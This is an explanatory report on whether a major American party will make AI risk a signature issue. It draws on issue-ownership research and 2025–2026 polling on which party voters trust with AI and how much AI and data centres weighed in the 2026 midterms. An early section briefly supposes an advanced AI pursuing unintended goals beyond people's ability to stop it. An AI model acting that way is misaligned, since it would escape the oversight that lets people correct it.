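# Whether a Major Political Party Will Adopt AI Risk as a Signature Issue

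## What it would mean for a party to own AI risk

Political scientists say a party "owns" an issue when the public has a lasting belief that it handles the issue better than its rivals, or cares about it more. American voters have long trusted Democrats more with health care and Republicans more with crime, through many changes of leader and government. No party has a long-standing reputation of this kind on advanced artificial intelligence. A major party could try to build one around the technology's dangers, and whether any party does will depend partly on which dangers people have in mind.

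### AI risk and the wider politics of AI

AI risk is the danger that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm. The harm could come from misuse, such as someone using an AI system to design a biological weapon or bring down a power grid. It could also come from loss of control, if a system pursued goals its makers didn't intend and people could no longer stop it. The worry is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them.

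Most political argument about AI concerns issues other than catastrophic risk. Residents object to data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, and households blame them for rising electricity bills. Workers fear for their jobs, parents worry about what chatbots tell their children, and candidates worry about deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings of real people. A politician can act on all of these complaints without having a view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone who opposes a data centre because of its water use may regard talk of catastrophe as science fiction, while people who fear losing control of AI may be happy to see the same data centre built in their own country under strict rules. So a party could come to own AI as an issue of bills and jobs while no party owned AI risk.

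News coverage often treats these subjects as one. After the midterm elections of November 2026, Revell (2026), in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, expected closer scrutiny of data centres and their demand for power. That forecast concerns the politics of AI and should not be counted as evidence about AI risk. Politicians also combine the subjects on purpose. Issue bundling means campaigning on one concern by joining it to others, as when a candidate attacks data centres, job losses and uncontrollable machines in the same speech. Bundling may well be how AI risk reaches most voters, but it makes election results hard to interpret, because a win based on electricity bills does not show that anyone voted out of concern about catastrophe.

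A smaller complication is that an American official who speaks of super intelligence may now mean an ordinary chatbot. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". As Franzen (2026) points out in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, the order changed the government's terminology but did not establish that current systems had surpassed human intelligence.

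### Ownership, signature issues and salience

Health care is an example of well-established ownership. Egan's *Partisan Priorities* traces the Democrats' attachment to it from Harry Truman's failed attempt to extend coverage to nearly everyone, through Lyndon Johnson's creation of Medicare and Medicaid in 1965 (public insurance for older and for poorer Americans), to the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Labour unions organised support along the way, and sometimes helped to defeat plans they thought too timid. The Gallup Poll first asked in 1945 which party would do better at "improving the health of the people", and Americans have usually favoured the Democrats since, often by double digits. The Democrats' reputation hardly changed when a Republican Congress passed George W. Bush's plan to add prescription drugs to Medicare in 2003. Similarly, Bill Clinton's efforts in the 1990s to cut taxes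 for families barely reduced the Republicans' lead on taxes.

A single law, even a large and popular one, does not transfer ownership of an issue from one party to another. Egan defines issue ownership as a long-term positive association between a party and an issue in the public's mind, which the party creates and reinforces by giving the issue priority in lawmaking and spending. By that definition, a good speech about AI would do very little to help a party own the issue.

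Voters may think a party handles an issue better than its rivals, or only that it cares more about the issue, and the difference matters for AI. *Party strategies* (Magyar, Wagner and Zur, 2023) reviews research in which parties gained votes when people thought them competent on an issue that mattered, but did not necessarily gain when people merely associated them with it. A party could become known for worrying about AI and gain no votes from it if voters doubted that it would know what to do.

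A signature issue is one that a party chooses to campaign on, spends resources on and becomes known for among voters. A party has more control over its signature issues than over which issues it owns, and it can establish one faster. Republican fiscal policy was long based on balanced budgets. In 1977 Republicans in Congress introduced a bill to cut income tax rates by about 30 percent, though it had little chance of passing. Four years later the same proposal was the centrepiece of Ronald Reagan's tax law, and from 1981 to 2012 survey respondents consistently rated Republicans better on taxes. But anti-tax activists had been working inside the party for years by then, and most Americans already thought their taxes were too high, so a party might not be able to move as fast on a less familiar subject.

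Salience is how much an issue weighs in voters' minds or in a party's campaign. A party's reputation on an issue wins it few votes if voters aren't thinking about that issue. Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case Study*, compared news reports, voters' own lists of important problems and their votes in presidential elections from 1960 to 1992. Opposing candidates stressed different problems, and election outcomes varied with the problems that concerned voters. On this account, candidates compete largely over which issues voters will have in mind when they vote.

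Later evidence is more mixed. Egan notes that other researchers found candidates converging on whatever the electorate already cared about. If that is the stronger tendency, a major party will probably not talk much about AI risk until voters do. The exception would be an issue entrepreneur, a politician or party that raises a neglected issue to gain from it. The research that Magyar and colleagues survey suggests that small parties do this more often than large ones. In that research, large parties tend to stress what voters already find important, while small parties tend to take extreme positions, particularly on issues their rivals have left alone.

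### Does everyone want the same thing?

In *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, Stokes (1963) argued that much of politics does not fit the earlier model, in which parties move along a left-right line to get closest to the most voters. On a valence issue, nearly everyone wants the same result, so parties compete on competence, whereas on a position issue voters and parties want different things. Magyar and colleagues use the economy as an example. Everyone wants a strong economy, so the state of the economy is a valence issue, but whether to strengthen it by raising taxes and benefits or by cutting both is a position issue.

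AI risk divides in the same way. Almost nobody wants a catastrophe, but people disagree about whether governments should license frontier models, require tests before release, halt development altogether or leave safety to the companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which technology executives signed in September 2026, is one answer. As Franzen describes it, the accord relies on corporate commitments, with company-run safeguards, external audits and oversight by company boards, and creates no statutory regulator. A party that wanted such a regulator could profess the same goal and still oppose the accord's approach.

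In Egan's account, ownership has limited relevance beyond issues with a shared goal. A party can improve its reputation with almost everyone by becoming the party of clean air or safe streets, but on abortion or guns, any stance that pleases some voters repels others. Under his test, a goal is shared only if Americans of all ideologies hold the federal government responsible for reaching it and agree that the government should spend money on it. A voter may dislike the idea of an AI catastrophe but still think that the danger is imaginary or that engineers should deal with it. If enough voters think this way, and they divide by party, AI risk as an issue would resemble guns more than health care. A party strongly identified with AI risk might then win credit only from people who already agreed with it.

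### Five signs that a party has adopted an issue

Reputations are hard to observe while they are forming. Five things are easier to check:

1. The party makes a commitment in its platform or manifesto.
2. Its leaders raise the issue repeatedly.
3. It puts advertising money behind the issue.
4. Its members cast votes or pass laws that cost the party something.
5. Voters trust it on the issue by a clear lead over its rivals.

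The later sections test parties against these signs. Commitments, speeches, advertising and politically risky votes would together make AI risk a signature issue. To own the issue, a party would also need a lasting lead in public trust on it.

A written commitment is the easiest of the five for a party to make. American parties normally adopt a national platform at the convention that nominates their presidential candidate, so the next ones are due in 2028, while British parties publish a manifesto before each general election. The Manifesto Project codes these documents so that researchers can compare parties across countries and years, and the Comparative Campaign Dynamics Dataset covers what parties say in major newspapers before elections. Magyar and colleagues report that such measures agree well on where a party stands at a given moment but not on how its position has changed. A new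 paragraph about AI in a manifesto is therefore weak evidence of a shift unless something else has changed too.

Votes that require a party to give something up are probably the most informative sign, and taxes are again a good example. By 2012 all but six of the 242 Republicans in the House had signed a pledge to oppose any increase in income tax rates. That April, a CNN survey found that 72 percent of adults supported a tax rate of at least 30 percent for people who earned $1 million or more. Republicans refused to consider it. Richard Lugar, a six-term Republican senator from Indiana, had declined to sign the pledge. He lost his party's nomination that year to a challenger who had signed, after the Club for Growth, an anti-tax group, spent an estimated $1.7 million against him. A party that will forgo a popular policy and punish its own dissenters has plainly adopted an issue. With AI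 risk, a party might have to give up donations from technology companies, or investment in a legislator's home district.

The standard way to measure trust is to ask people which party they "trust to do a better job handling" a named issue. *The Meaning and Measure of Issue Ownership* (Egan 2013) traces this form of question to Petrocik's work. National surveys included more than 6,000 such questions over four decades. The question has two weaknesses when applied to AI. Respondents asked about "AI" may answer with electricity bills in mind, and because the subject is new, they may name the party they already like. A party's lead on AI is therefore stronger evidence of trust on AI if it is larger than the party's lead on unrelated issues, and stronger still if it lasts through a bad year for the party.

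### The American institutions involved

Most candidates for Congress have to win a primary, in which voters choose a party's nominee, and then a general election against other parties' nominees. Many districts lean so heavily towards one party that its primary effectively decides who wins the seat. Turnout is also lower in primaries, which gives organised groups and outside money more influence, as Lugar found. A faction that wants its party to take up AI risk, or to leave it alone, therefore has good reason to contest primaries.

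Every two years Americans elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Midterms are the elections halfway through a president's four-year term. Voters often use them to judge a president who is not on the ballot, and a large swing toward one party for that reason can elect candidates with many different views on AI.

Federal law limits what a donor may give directly to a candidate, but a super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. In 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump. Franzen notes that this was a personal contribution, not a corporate one. Because super PACs are legally separate from candidates, their ads about AI are better evidence of what donors want than of what a party has decided.

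Preemption means a federal rule overrides state laws. States have passed AI laws, and Congress could replace them with a stricter national standard, a looser one or almost nothing. A vote on preemption can reveal more about a party than a vote for "AI safety" in general, because it affects existing laws.

The president can veto a bill that Congress has passed. It then becomes law only if two thirds of those voting in each chamber pass it again.

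Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the midterms of 3 November 2026. By 4 December, with two House races still open, they had 260 of the 435 seats, the largest majority for either party since the 1990 elections, according to *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026). They will also have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who caucus with them.

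From January 2027 the new Democratic majority can investigate the administration, bargain over spending, pass bills and block nominees. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a law on frontier AI that Trump opposed would need many Republican votes. For the rest of his term, Democrats can show commitment more easily by how they vote than by enacting laws.

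It is unclear how far Democrats want to own AI risk. Franzen saw "no single Democratic AI mandate" in the election result. Voters were angry about high prices and the war with Iran and concerned about corruption, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026), and the party's plans for its first 100 days include swift votes on health care, an issue it already owns, to reverse cuts to Medicaid and restore tax credits under the Affordable Care Act.

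## How voters come to trust one party with an issue

Political scientists disagree about how voters come to trust one party more than its rivals on an issue. Some attribute this to the party's decades of work on the problem, others to a rival's failures in office. At the start of 2026, Americans trusted the two parties about equally on AI. By October, Democrats led on AI in several polls, but they also led on nearly every other issue.

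### Where reputations come from

Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie argued in *Explaining and Predicting Elections* (1983), a study of 23 democracies, that parties seldom debate each other on the same subject. Each party talks about the subjects on which voters already favour it and keeps quiet about the rest, a practice called selective emphasis. A socialist party campaigns on welfare and a conservative one on law and order, and the election result depends a good deal on which subject gets more attention. They thought most kinds of issue reliably help one side, but they called a few "erratic", including the government's record, because events could make them help either side.

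AI risk does not obviously belong to either party. If voters see it as a security threat, such as terrorists with biological weapons or foreign hackers, they may turn to Republicans, whom they already trust more on crime and the border. If they see it as a result of companies cutting corners, they may prefer Democrats, who have usually been more willing to regulate business. So the party that benefits may be the one whose description of the problem voters accept.

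In a 1996 article on presidential elections, Petrocik argued that a party's politicians keep returning to a problem with new laws and programmes because groups in the party's coalition want it solved. After years of this, voters assume the party is serious about the problem. Petrocik contrasted this durable ownership with a short-term "lease". When a government presides over a recession, a failing war or a corruption scandal, voters hand the issue to the opposition, which keeps it only until they have something to blame it for in turn.

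Both patterns appear in polling records from NBC News (2026), which has asked since the early 1990s which party would do better on various issues. Democrats led on health care in every survey from October 1991 to March 2026. Their lead fell from 48 points in March 1993 to 6 in December 2013, soon after the botched launch of the Affordable Care Act's insurance website, but was back at 20 by March 2026. Leads on the economy appear to be more temporary. Democrats led by 18 points in January 2008, late in George W. Bush's presidency, but the parties were tied by March 2010, a little over a year after Barack Obama took office. Republicans led by 21 points in September 2023, under Joe Biden, but that lead had disappeared by March 2026, with Trump back in office.

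AI could easily become a leased issue. If an AI system did serious harm during Trump's term, voters would probably blame his party first, whatever Democrats had proposed. A Democratic president elected in 2028 would then be answerable for the next accident.

Egan doubts that performance explains lasting ownership. In *Partisan Priorities*, he found that parties neither get better results on the issues they own nor have more popular policies on them. He attributes ownership instead to the priority parties give those issues when they hold power. Parties also tend to be rigid on the issues they own, and pay less attention to public opinion on them than on other issues. If Egan is right, a party could own AI risk while holding a policy that most voters dislike, as long as nobody doubted its commitment. But an opposition party would find ownership hard to build, because it can't direct spending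 and can rarely pass laws. Democrats can already seek the short-term ownership that Petrocik calls a lease, but they probably need to hold the presidency to build the kind Egan describes.

Stefaan Walgrave, Jonas Lefevere and Anke Tresch used a survey of Belgian voters in *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership* (2012) to separate competence ownership from associative ownership, which a party has when it is the one that comes to mind on an issue. Someone may think of the Greens when the environment comes up and still not want them in charge of it. In the United States, Trump has hosted technology executives at an AI summit and renamed the technology, so Republicans may well be the party that voters now associate with AI. That would not help the party much with people who think he is promoting something dangerous. American pollsters generally ask about competence, so their polls don't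 show which party voters associate with AI.

### What the trust question measures

NBC's interviewers ask which party would do a better job of "dealing with artificial intelligence". They tell people they can choose a party, say both are about the same, or say neither would do a good job. Other pollsters offer fewer alternatives to choosing a party.

Party loyalty probably shapes many voters' answers when pollsters ask which party they favour on AI. In April 2026 Fox News (2026) polled 1,001 registered voters, who favoured Democrats on AI by 51 to 46 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Among Republicans, 84 percent chose their own party and 13 percent chose the Democrats. Most of those Republicans probably had not compared the parties' AI policies. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) points out that politicians change their positions on AI so often that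 voters struggle to work out what either party plans to do.

Party loyalty seems to affect related questions too. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, the Pew Research Center asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to do so, against 36 percent of Democrats. For the European Union, 54 percent of Democrats expressed trust, against a third of Republicans. Many respondents were probably judging who was in charge, though some may have known the details of European AI law.

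Asking which party people associate with an issue would reduce this problem, since a loyal Republican can admit that Democrats come to mind on the environment without endorsing them. But no wording can make "artificial intelligence" mean the same thing to everyone. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which, he said, "the robots came back and killed everybody". If he told a pollster which party he trusted on AI, the pollster couldn't tell whether he was thinking of lost jobs or of robots killing people.

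In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on 29 September, registered voters preferred Democrats on AI by 42 to 29 percent. That 13-point lead was about what the party's general standing would predict. The same voters wanted a Democratic House by 12 points, and they preferred Democrats on the six other issues in the survey by an average of 11. On health care, which Democrats do own, the lead was 24 points.

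### Which party Americans trust on AI

The earliest polls found that small and nearly equal shares of voters trusted each party more on AI. Navigator, a polling project with progressive advisers, surveyed 1,000 registered voters online in December 2025. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports that 23 percent of them trusted Democrats more on AI and 25 percent trusted Republicans more. Most of the rest trusted neither party or didn't know. In NBC's March poll, also of 1,000 registered voters, Republicans led by 20 to 19 percent, while 24 percent thought the parties were about the same and 33 percent thought neither would do a good job. In total, 57 percent gave one of those last two answers about AI, compared with 19 percent about the economy.

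The autumn polls disagree about which party voters trust more on AI. Republicans led by 42 to 40 percent in a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September, their only lead on any issue in that survey, according to Rothschild. At the end of the month, an Associated Press-NORC poll found that 23 percent trusted Democrats more, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. A week later, Democrats led by 32 to 23 percent in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

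The raw leads are hard to compare because the pollsters offered such different answer options. The last column gives a fairer measure, the Democrats' share among people who chose either party.

| When | Source | Respondents | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers | Democrats' share of those choosing a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–8 December 2025 | Russell and colleagues, for Navigator | 1,000 registered voters | 23% | 25% | 52% | 48% |
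| 27 February–3 March 2026 | NBC News | 1,000 registered voters | 19% | 20% | 61% | 49% |
| 17–20 April 2026 | Fox News | 1,001 registered voters | 51% | 46% | 3% | 53% |
| Released 15 September 2026 | Rothschild, on New York Times/Siena | Voters | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| 24–28 September 2026 | Labow, on AP-NORC | 2,140 adults | 23% | 21% | 56% | 52% |
| Released 29 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Registered voters | 42% | 29% | 29% | 59% |
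| 1–5 October 2026 | Navigator Research | Americans | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |

On this measure the parties were nearly level until mid-September, and Democrats were clearly ahead in two of the three polls after that. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that likely voters also trusted Democrats more on AI in the Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on a survey of 1,074 likely voters in almost the same week, describes a "significant advantage" for the party. That result is a little more persuasive because Rasmussen's polls have often leaned Republican.

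AP-NORC found almost no gap a few days later, most likely because it interviewed a different group of people. Its sample covered all adults, including many who don't vote and follow politics less closely, while YouGov's result was for likely voters in an autumn when voters preferred Democrats overall. The "neither" option may also have mattered, because many of the 39 percent who trusted neither party would probably have named the party they were about to vote for if pressed to choose. But only 18 percent avoided choosing in the New York Times/Siena poll and Republicans still came out slightly ahead, so pressing people to choose doesn't always favour Democrats.

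The difference may also come from how pollsters recruit. AP-NORC uses a panel recruited at random, while YouGov's respondents volunteer, and volunteers may have firmer political opinions. But Navigator also used volunteers in December 2025 and found a near tie, so recruitment is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Chance could also explain some of it. Given its margin of error, the AP-NORC survey is consistent with any result from a Republican lead of about two points to a Democratic lead of about six.

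The New York Times/Siena result is harder to explain. Its sample can't have been unusually Republican, because the same voters preferred Democrats by 7 points on the economy, 8 on the cost of living and 10 on the deficit. Perhaps opinion on AI moved in the following two weeks, in which case voters can't have held their earlier views very firmly.

In the same poll, Republicans led on AI by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those aged 18 to 29. A party that kept the youngest group's trust as those voters aged would start to build a lasting reputation on the issue. But young voters lean Democratic on many subjects, so their answers about AI may largely reflect that.

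Navigator's two surveys are the best evidence of change over time, because the same project ran both. Between December and October, the Democrats went from 2 points behind to 9 ahead. Most of the change came from people who had not previously picked a party, since Republican support fell by only 2 points. However, Navigator's October report calls the Republican side "Trump and Republicans". If the survey question also changed to that wording, the president's unpopularity may have lowered his party's support by a few points.

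Democrats made a similar gain on the cost of living. In February, AP-NORC found adults about evenly split over which party would handle it better. By early October, *Voters favor Democrats on key issues but lack faith in either party* (Beaumont and Sanders, 2026) reported a Democratic lead of 38 to 27 percent among registered voters. The comparison is rough because the two surveys covered different groups, but 11-point gains on both prices and AI in the same year suggest a general swing toward Democrats.

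Mills and Curi quote Rishi Bharwani of Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation, who thinks Democrats are "taking a meaningful advantage" on an issue that had looked like a "jump ball". He is probably right about the autumn of 2026, but it is more doubtful that the advantage comes from AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23 percent trusted Democrats more than Republicans, so at least 44 percent disapproved without trusting Democrats more. That is a weak lease on the issue, even by Petrocik's standard, because most of the voters who find fault with the government have not yet turned to the opposition.

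All of these surveys took place before the 3 November election, so they can't show whether the Democrats' victory has changed anyone's mind. They were also about AI in general rather than AI risk.

### Do Democratic and Republican voters want the same thing?

The AP-NORC poll gives some reason to treat AI risk as a valence issue, meaning one on which voters share a goal. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control, and Labow reports similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. Voters in both parties also agreed on protecting workers and promoting innovation. In Navigator's December survey, 63 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation.

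This partly meets Egan's test for a shared goal, but it doesn't show that voters would agree to spend federal money on that goal. Support for human control of AI is also easy to express, because hardly anyone would tell an interviewer that AI should escape it, and the question didn't ask what people would give up for it.

Republicans and Democrats start to differ when a question involves a trade-off. According to the Associated Press story in Fortune, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to want the government to prioritise economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats cared more about environmental harm. In Navigator's December survey, Republicans supported a local data centre by 15 points and Democrats opposed one by 5.

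Opinion on the speed of AI development lies somewhere in between. In early May 2026, 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too fast, according to YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026). YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* put the figures at 71 and 66 percent at the end of that month. YouGov found 68 and 56 percent in late July, and AP-NORC found 76 and 54 percent in September.

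The gap between the parties went from 9 points to 5, then to 12 and then to 22. Much of this change could be noise, because each party's voters make up only part of a sample and the pollsters used different questions. The September figure is large enough to take seriously, though one survey by a different organisation can't establish a trend. Even in September, a majority of Republicans agreed with a majority of Democrats. YouGov's July poll also asked about a large increase in military spending, which 65 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats favoured. A split like that is normal for a position issue, and opinion on the speed of AI was much less divided.

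Pew's older figures suggest that some of the agreement was temporary. In June 2025, among 5,023 adults, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Anderson and Bishop show that Democrats' concern had risen from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and then to 51. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats during those earlier years, but their concern had fallen by 9 points since 2023, so the parties were moving in opposite directions when Pew found them nearly equal. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that about half of Americans were still more concerned than excited by August 2026, but the total can stay steady while concern rises in one party and falls in the other.

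Views of AI companies have split more clearly by party. Axios reports that OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris Poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. In the same poll, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said they had become more positive about AI over the past year. Anthropic was an exception, with a reputation gap of only 1 point. It had clashed with the Trump administration over safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Voters seem to judge these companies partly by their relations with the president. If so, a policy that restricts the companies could divide voters by party even when its goal does not.

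However, Republican opinion hasn't moved steadily in one direction. Gallup (2026) found that Republicans were still the most trusting political group on AI, but their trust had fallen from 41 to 35 percent in a year, the largest drop of any group. Navigator put AI's net favourability among Republicans at plus 17 in December 2025, minus 1 in September 2026 and plus 15 in October, a few weeks after Trump's summit. Trump may have won back some of them, though older men also became much more favourable that month, and subgroup figures fluctuate a lot.

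On this evidence, AI risk is still mostly a valence issue among voters, but it could become a position issue within a few years. Voters in both parties want people to stay in control of AI, and most in both parties think it is moving too fast. They differ more over what they would trade for safety, with Republicans putting more weight on economic growth and keeping up with China. A party that promised human control would start with most of the country on its side. But it could hardly become known for AI risk without presenting a plan, and a plan that let China catch up would make it harder to win over Republican voters.

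## How much weight AI carries when people vote

A voter may think Democrats would handle AI better than Republicans and still vote based on the price of groceries. In 2026 very few Americans named AI as their main reason for voting. Many more gave it some weight, but it is hard to tell how many of them voted differently because of it.

### Why trust alone wins few votes

*Issue Salience, Issue Ownership and Issue-Based Vote Choice* (Bélanger and Meguid, 2005) tested the connection between trust and salience with surveys from the 1997 and 2000 Canadian federal elections. Interviewers asked people how important issues such as jobs, crime and taxes were to them personally, and which party would be best at handling each one. Because loyal voters tend to name their own party, the analysis of each party's vote left out that party's supporters.

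In simplified form, the model for each issue is:

log-odds of voting for a party = a + b × salience + c × ownership + d × (salience × ownership)

Log-odds are a probability on a stretched scale, so a higher value means the voter is more likely to choose the party. Salience is 1 if the voter calls the issue very important and 0 if not. Ownership is +1 if the voter thinks this party is best on the issue, −1 if the voter thinks another party is, and 0 if the voter thinks no party is. The effect of ownership is c for voters who don't call the issue very important, because the last term is then zero, and c + d for voters who do. If ownership mattered only when the voter called the issue very important, c would be zero and d would be positive.

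The results point that way but are less clear-cut. In 1997, trust had a statistically significant effect in 15 of the 25 combinations of five parties and five issues among voters who thought the issue very important, and in 10 among voters who did not. In 2000 the figures were 18 and 9 out of 30. Adding salience also improved the fit of nine of the ten models, but the difference it made could be small. A hypothetical Ontario voter who thought the Reform Party was best on social programmes had a 70.5 percent chance of voting for it if the issue was not very important to them, and a 72.1 percent chance if it was. So salience seems to strengthen the effect of trust, but trust can matter a little without it.

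A simpler formula treats salience as all or nothing and gives a rough idea of the votes at stake:

net vote gain = share of voters for whom the issue is salient × net trust lead among them × share who change their vote because of it

Suppose, using invented figures, that a party leads by 20 points on AI among the voters who care most about it, and one in ten of them votes differently as a result. If these voters make up 3 percent of an electorate of 10,000, there are 300 of them. The party's net lead among them is 60 people, and a tenth of that is 6 votes, or 0.06 percent of the total. If they make up 15 percent, the party gains 30 votes, or 0.3 percent. The margin between the parties moves by twice as much if all the votes gained come from the rival party.

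The share who change their vote is the hardest of the three terms to measure. It is probably low, because many people who trust Democrats on AI would vote for them anyway.

### How many voters cared about AI

Estimates of how many Americans considered AI important in the 2026 election run from under 1 percent to more than half. The lowest come from questions that allow only one answer. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) report several of these from before the election, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports one from a poll the Republican firm Cygnal took afterwards. The highest come from questions that ask voters to rate an issue on its own. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) and *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) give examples.

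| Source | What voters answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hashim and colleagues, on New York Times/Siena | AI or data centres were the most important issue in deciding their vote (free choice) | Under 0.5% |
| Mills, on Cygnal | AI was what drove their vote | 1% |
| Hashim and colleagues, on Reuters/Ipsos | AI was the most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| Reason, on NBC News | AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
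| Lundry, on TrueDot.ai | Data centres were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| Lundry, on the AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" to their vote | About 25% |
| Stokel-Walker, on Reuters/Ipsos | Limiting the construction of AI data centres was very important or the most important issue | 42% |
| Lundry, on the NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% |

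Sampling error can't explain a gap this wide. The AP Voter Poll alone covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). Reuters/Ipsos got both 3 percent and 42 percent in polls published about a week apart. One question was about AI as a national problem and the other about limits on data centres, but most of the difference probably comes from the kind of answer each question allowed.

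*On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien 2003) explains why a question that allows only one answer can miss an issue people care about. It separates how important an issue is to someone from how much of a problem they think it currently is. Someone may care a great deal about national security and still not see it as a problem in peacetime. The model multiplies the two, and a person asked for the "most important problem" names only the issue with the highest product.

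Suppose a voter scores two issues out of ten, giving high prices 9 for importance and 8 for how bad the problem is, and AI 8 for each. Multiplying the scores gives 72 for prices and 64 for AI. If a poll asks her to name one problem, she says "prices", and the poll records nothing about AI, although she is nearly as concerned about it. If everyone in the country had the same scores, AI would get zero percent.

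How often people name an issue as a problem also depends on what else is going wrong. Wlezien used Gallup polls to study how often Americans named different kinds of problem. He compared their answers from 1973 to 2000 with the state of the economy and Americans' dislike of Russia, which he used as a sign of how threatened they felt. Together, these accounted for about 68 percent of the variation in how often people named problems unrelated to the economy or foreign affairs. The exact figure is uncertain because there are only 28 years of data, but it makes sense that people name other problems more often when they are less worried about war and recession.

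In the autumn of 2026, AI was competing with high prices and a war with Iran for voters' attention. If prices steadied and the war ended, more people might name AI as the top problem without caring about it any more than they do now. A recession could hide a real increase in concern about AI. So a rise from 3 to 6 percent in the share naming AI over the next few years would not by itself show that people cared more about it.

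Asking people about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" does little to help. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that the two wordings get very similar answers. People may also name the issue that everyone is talking about. *Measuring issue salience in British elections* (Johns, 2010) found that in 2005 many British respondents named an issue that was prominent in the campaign even though they weren't particularly knowledgeable about it. News coverage of data centres could have raised AI's share of answers in the same way.

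Polls that ask about each issue separately tend to overstate its importance, because a voter can call every issue important. In the NBC exit poll, 90 percent of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement. AI and data centres came well behind at 56 percent, and only 23 percent called them crucial.

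An experiment by the polling company TrueDot.ai suggests how much this kind of question overstates an issue's influence. According to Lundry, the company surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October and randomly split them in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33 percent said data centres had influenced their vote. OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably welcome evidence that voters don't mind data centres, so the survey's headline figure of 3 percent deserves some caution. But the random split makes the 24-point difference hard to dismiss, and the NBC figure of 56 percent is probably too high because it came from the same kind of question.

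The polls suggest that AI or data centres came first for between 1 and 3 percent of voters and carried some real weight for perhaps a quarter to a third. Even the low figure is new, since AI affected almost nobody's vote at the previous election, as Hashim and colleagues point out. In the New York Times/Siena poll of battleground states, AI ranked above crime, gun policies and racism, but its share was below 1 percent, so a few respondents could have changed the order. Nationally, the economy came first with 22 percent. If AI reached the 15 percent in the illustration, it would be one of the main subjects of American politics.

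These figures cover AI or data centres in general, so AI risk alone must carry less weight. When TrueDot.ai asked what worried people about data centres, 23 percent chose higher electricity bills and 15 percent chose harms from AI. If voters who called data centres crucial to their vote had the same mix of worries, only about 4 percent of the electorate both called data centres crucial and worried mainly about harms from AI. This estimate combines different surveys, and "harms" could include lost jobs or deepfakes as well as catastrophe.

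### Did AI change votes in the midterms?

In the last week of the campaign, groups on both sides argued about how much AI would matter. According to Hashim and colleagues, industry-backed groups claimed people did not dislike AI enough to change their votes, and accused AI safety groups of trying to take credit for wins that would have other causes. The safety groups published analyses and ran new ads almost every day to argue the opposite. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since a politician who believes AI decides elections has more reason to regulate it.

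Hashim and colleagues thought that AI was not a top issue for many voters, but that it fed into wider worries about corruption, lost jobs and electricity bills, issues on which voters already favoured Democrats.

Journalists and analysts continued the argument after the results came in. Reason called the midterms a data centre election, citing exit polls and the fact that voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot measure. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres had helped Democrats win. Lundry disagreed, arguing that the election was about the cost of living and that data centres were the part of that problem voters could see and vote against.

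CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls showing that people who opposed data centres tended to vote for Democrats nationally. The same report found that in Ohio, where Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated Republican Senator Jon Husted, opponents of a local data centre voted for Brown.

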